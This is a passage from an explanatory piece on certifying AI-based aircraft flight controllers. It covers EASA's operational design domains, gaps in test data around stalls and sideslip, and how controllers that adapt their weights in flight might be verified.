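EASA's approach requires developers to declare an operational design domain, the operating conditions for which they design and check the trained part of a system. For a flight controller, this might include ranges of speed, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip. The evidence of safety applies only inside the domain, so the aircraft also needs a way to detect when it has left the domain and a safe way to respond.

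A domain defined only by a range for each input can include conditions that nobody has measured. In the earlier example of a wind-tunnel table, the team measured angles of attack up to 20 degrees without sideslip, but only up to 10 degrees with sideslip, which went up to 15 degrees. A domain that permits any angle of attack up to 20 degrees with any sideslip up to 15 degrees covers 20 cells, six of which are empty. The developers would have to declare which combinations are permitted. Some conditions, such as ice on the wing, may not appear in the inputs.

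In many uses of AI, leaving the domain is manageable. If fog obscures the view of a camera used to detect other traffic, the system can switch the camera off and tell the pilot. But when an upset carries a flight controller out of its domain, the aircraft is already in danger, and the backup controller has to fly it in conditions for which there is little data. A conventional backup may be easier to inspect than a network, but its aerodynamic table has the same gaps.

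The domain of a learned recovery system would have to consist mainly of stalls and spins, where the required evidence is hardest to collect. Engineers might still justify a small domain just past the stall, where NASA's enhanced airliner model matched recorded certification stalls well, and exclude fully developed spins.

### Approval of controllers that keep learning

The SAE and EUROCAE draft treats a trained model in service as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or not. A controller that changes its own weights in flight, as the Citation's did, doesn't fit this rule because the network in use at landing is no longer the one engineers verified before take-off.

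Certifying adaptive controllers was a problem long before the current interest in AI. Xargay and colleagues call it a major challenge, and add that large numbers of random simulations were the only checks available for neural networks that learn in flight. They present L1 control as easier to verify, partly because it needs to adapt only two parameters.

A strict ban on learning in flight is sensible for a first standard, but verification may eventually allow some exceptions. If the numbers a controller adjusts in flight always stay within fixed bounds, a verifier can treat them as extra inputs and check every possible value. The controller by Raguse and colleagues has 12 such numbers. The enclosure would be wider than for a frozen network, and the extra inputs might make the calculation too slow, but a successful proof would cover anything the controller could learn within those bounds.
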